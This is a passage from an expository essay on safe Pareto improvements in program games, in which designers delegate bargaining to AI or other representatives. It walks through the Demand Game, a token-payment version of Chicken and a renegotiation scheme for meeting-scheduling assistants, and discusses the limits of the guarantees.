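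The first assumption is more restrictive for the kind of agent Critch and colleagues discuss. Two copies of DUPOC with large budgets cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperation is strictly dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the assumption generally fails if representatives can make binding commitments of their own, delegate further or play repeatedly. Their result therefore covers designers who can read each other's instructions but whose representatives play the game in the ordinary way.

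Whether real representatives fit the assumptions is partly an empirical question. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) has begun to plan tests of whether AI models behave or reason in ways that would obstruct safe Pareto improvements.

### Agreeing on the instructions and checking them

Neither parliament can safely adopt the new instructions alone. If Aliceland's commission is forbidden to raise a military and Bobbesia's is not, Aliceland gets −5. Each parliament therefore has to make its instruction conditional, with wording such as "if the other side's instruction is the same as this one, play the modified game; otherwise play DM".

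Two such instructions form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove this for any safe Pareto improvement, provided that the default gives each designer at least her minimax payoff on average. In the Demand Game, the parliaments can check it without knowing anything about the default. A country that submits a different instruction faces DM and gets at most 0, while every outcome of the modified game gives it at least 0, so neither parliament can gain by deviating. These bounds on the payoffs are enough for both to know that they are in equilibrium, without foreseeing what their commissions will do. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of the argument by Critch and colleagues.

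Aliceland and Bobbesia do need to foresee each other's choice of instructions, as designers with two versions of CliqueBot did, and a mismatch does more harm here. If the two instructions differ by one space, both commissions play DM and the countries go to war. A gentler fallback, such as playing the original game as well as possible, would avoid this. But then Bobbesia could order its commission to play DM regardless, and Aliceland's commission, seeing that order, would do best not to play DM.

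The parliaments may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a variant of DL under which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both leaders demand it. Aliceland would prefer this variant, and Bobbesia would prefer the original. One parliament can settle the disagreement by accepting whichever improvement the other demands, since either is better than risking war. But each would rather the other made this concession, so some of the original bargaining problem returns.

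In some games one designer can make the change alone. Suppose two robots share a resource and each also chooses which of two projects to work on. Whatever Robot 2 does, Robot 1 does better by stealing the resource, so Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's designer can forbid theft and tell her robot to value the honest outcomes as it would have valued the corresponding dishonest ones. Robot 2 then does better by allowing free access, and the robots face the same choice of projects as before. If their project choices would have given the designers payoffs of 2 and 4, the designers now get 3 and 5. Each designer gains at least 1 whatever projects the robots choose. Robot 2's designer doesn't have to change his instructions, but his robot has to see and believe Robot 1's new ones.

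An instruction about what a representative values is harder for others to believe. Aliceland could publicly set its commission's reward for a clash of leaders at −3 and privately promise to make up the difference. Its commission would then always demand the desert, and Aliceland would get at least 1. Bobbesia could not see the private promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Bobbesia could see, for example, whether Aliceland had raised a military.

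Their 2026 paper uses tokens in a way that doesn't require artificial goals. In its version of the game of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Conceding is strictly dominated by swerving. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper first, and then to act on what they have written:

| | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
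|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 hands over 3 of her 8 points. If both write "dare", a lottery makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff v has become v/2 + 2.5, so the two games are equivalent, and no payoff has fallen.

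These are the players' real payoffs, so nobody has to trust a claim about what a representative values. But the players must be able to enforce both the payments and the lottery, and writing "dare" twice must still lead to a loss, or the games would not be equivalent. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger.

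### Designers who do assign probabilities

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) drop the assumption that designers refuse to assign probabilities. Each designer has beliefs about which program the other will submit, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The result is a subjective equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the beliefs may be badly wrong.

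In the main example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their designers. If both choose slot 1, the first designer gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose slot 2, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If both choose slot 3, each gets 1. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both designers get 0. Suppose each designer thinks the other will probably submit a program that chooses its own designer's favourite slot, but switches if the other program always chooses a different one. The first designer then submits "always slot 1", the second submits "always slot 2", and the meeting never happens.

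DiGiovanni and colleagues add a way to renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both designers. When two such programs meet, they:

1. work out what the two default programs would do against each other;
2. apply both rules to that outcome;
3. play the replacement if the rules agree on it, and the default outcome if they don't.

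If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the default program simply plays. In the meeting example, both rules might replace any failure to meet with slot 3.

A designer never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to her program if she is certain that the other program won't treat hers worse because of it. If the two programs' rules for renegotiating disagree, she gets what she would have got without renegotiation, and if they agree, she gets at least as much.

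Here the designers don't have to foresee the default outcome, but their programs have to compute it. That is easy for "always slot 1", but if the default programs were two copies of DUPOC, computing the outcome would involve the proof search that makes their behaviour so hard to find out by running them. The model assumes that all programs halt, but it sets no limit on how long they take.

The rules also have to agree, so the original disagreement could return. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. A fixed procedure then picks an efficient outcome from the replacements in both sets. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one designer without being worse for the other. They prove that designers can then secure what they call the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff each designer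 gets in any efficient outcome.

In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each designer. If lotteries over slots are possible, then after a failure to meet, designer 1 can add to her set every outcome that gives designer 2 exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. Designer 2 can do the same with the roles swapped. The two additions overlap where both get 1, so each designer is sure to get at least 1.

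Designer 1 risks little by this, because she has offered designer 2 no more than his worst efficient payoff. If she also offered an outcome worth 2 to each, he would have a reason to refuse slot 1, her favourite, and insist on the better offer. The guarantee is therefore only 1 each, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each on average. The paper proves that in games of this kind some subjective equilibria give the designers no more than the guaranteed payoffs.

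The strength of the guarantee depends on the game. In the full Demand Game, the outcome that gives one country 5 and the other −5 is efficient, because no other outcome gives the first country as much. The guaranteed minimum for each country is therefore −5, which is worse than war. If the parliaments first exclude the unarmed actions, the minimum rises to 0 and the guarantee rules out war.

It also depends on foreseeing choices, because each designer must be *certain* that the other's program won't respond to her additional offers by withdrawing something she wanted. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other designer has no incentive to make it do this, but they leave open which plausible conditions would make the assumption false. It would fail for a designer who thinks her opponent regards any flexibility as weakness.

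### What the guarantee leaves out

Designers can know that one way of delegating is a safe Pareto improvement on another without predicting what will happen under either. After adopting the new instructions, the parliaments still don't know who will get the desert. The two games have the same strategic structure, so predicting which equilibrium the commissions will reach is as hard in the second game as in the first.

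The ranking also doesn't show how much better the new instructions are. Each country gains 4 points if there would have been a war without them, and nothing if not. If drafting and verifying the instructions reduced each country's payoff by 0.1 points, the change would be worthwhile on average only if the chance of war without them were above 1 in 40. The parliaments would then have to estimate that chance, which is the kind of forecast they had hoped to avoid.

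Designers who accept only safe Pareto improvements may also have to turn down deals that would benefit them all on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the representatives might reach (4, 0) or (0, 4), but the designers could instead order them to play an outcome worth 3 to each. If those first two outcomes are equally likely and the only ones the representatives might reach by default, each designer averages 2 without the order, so both can expect to gain by giving it. But the order isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because whichever designer would have got 4 gets 3 instead. To justify it, the designers would need to forecast how their representatives would have played.
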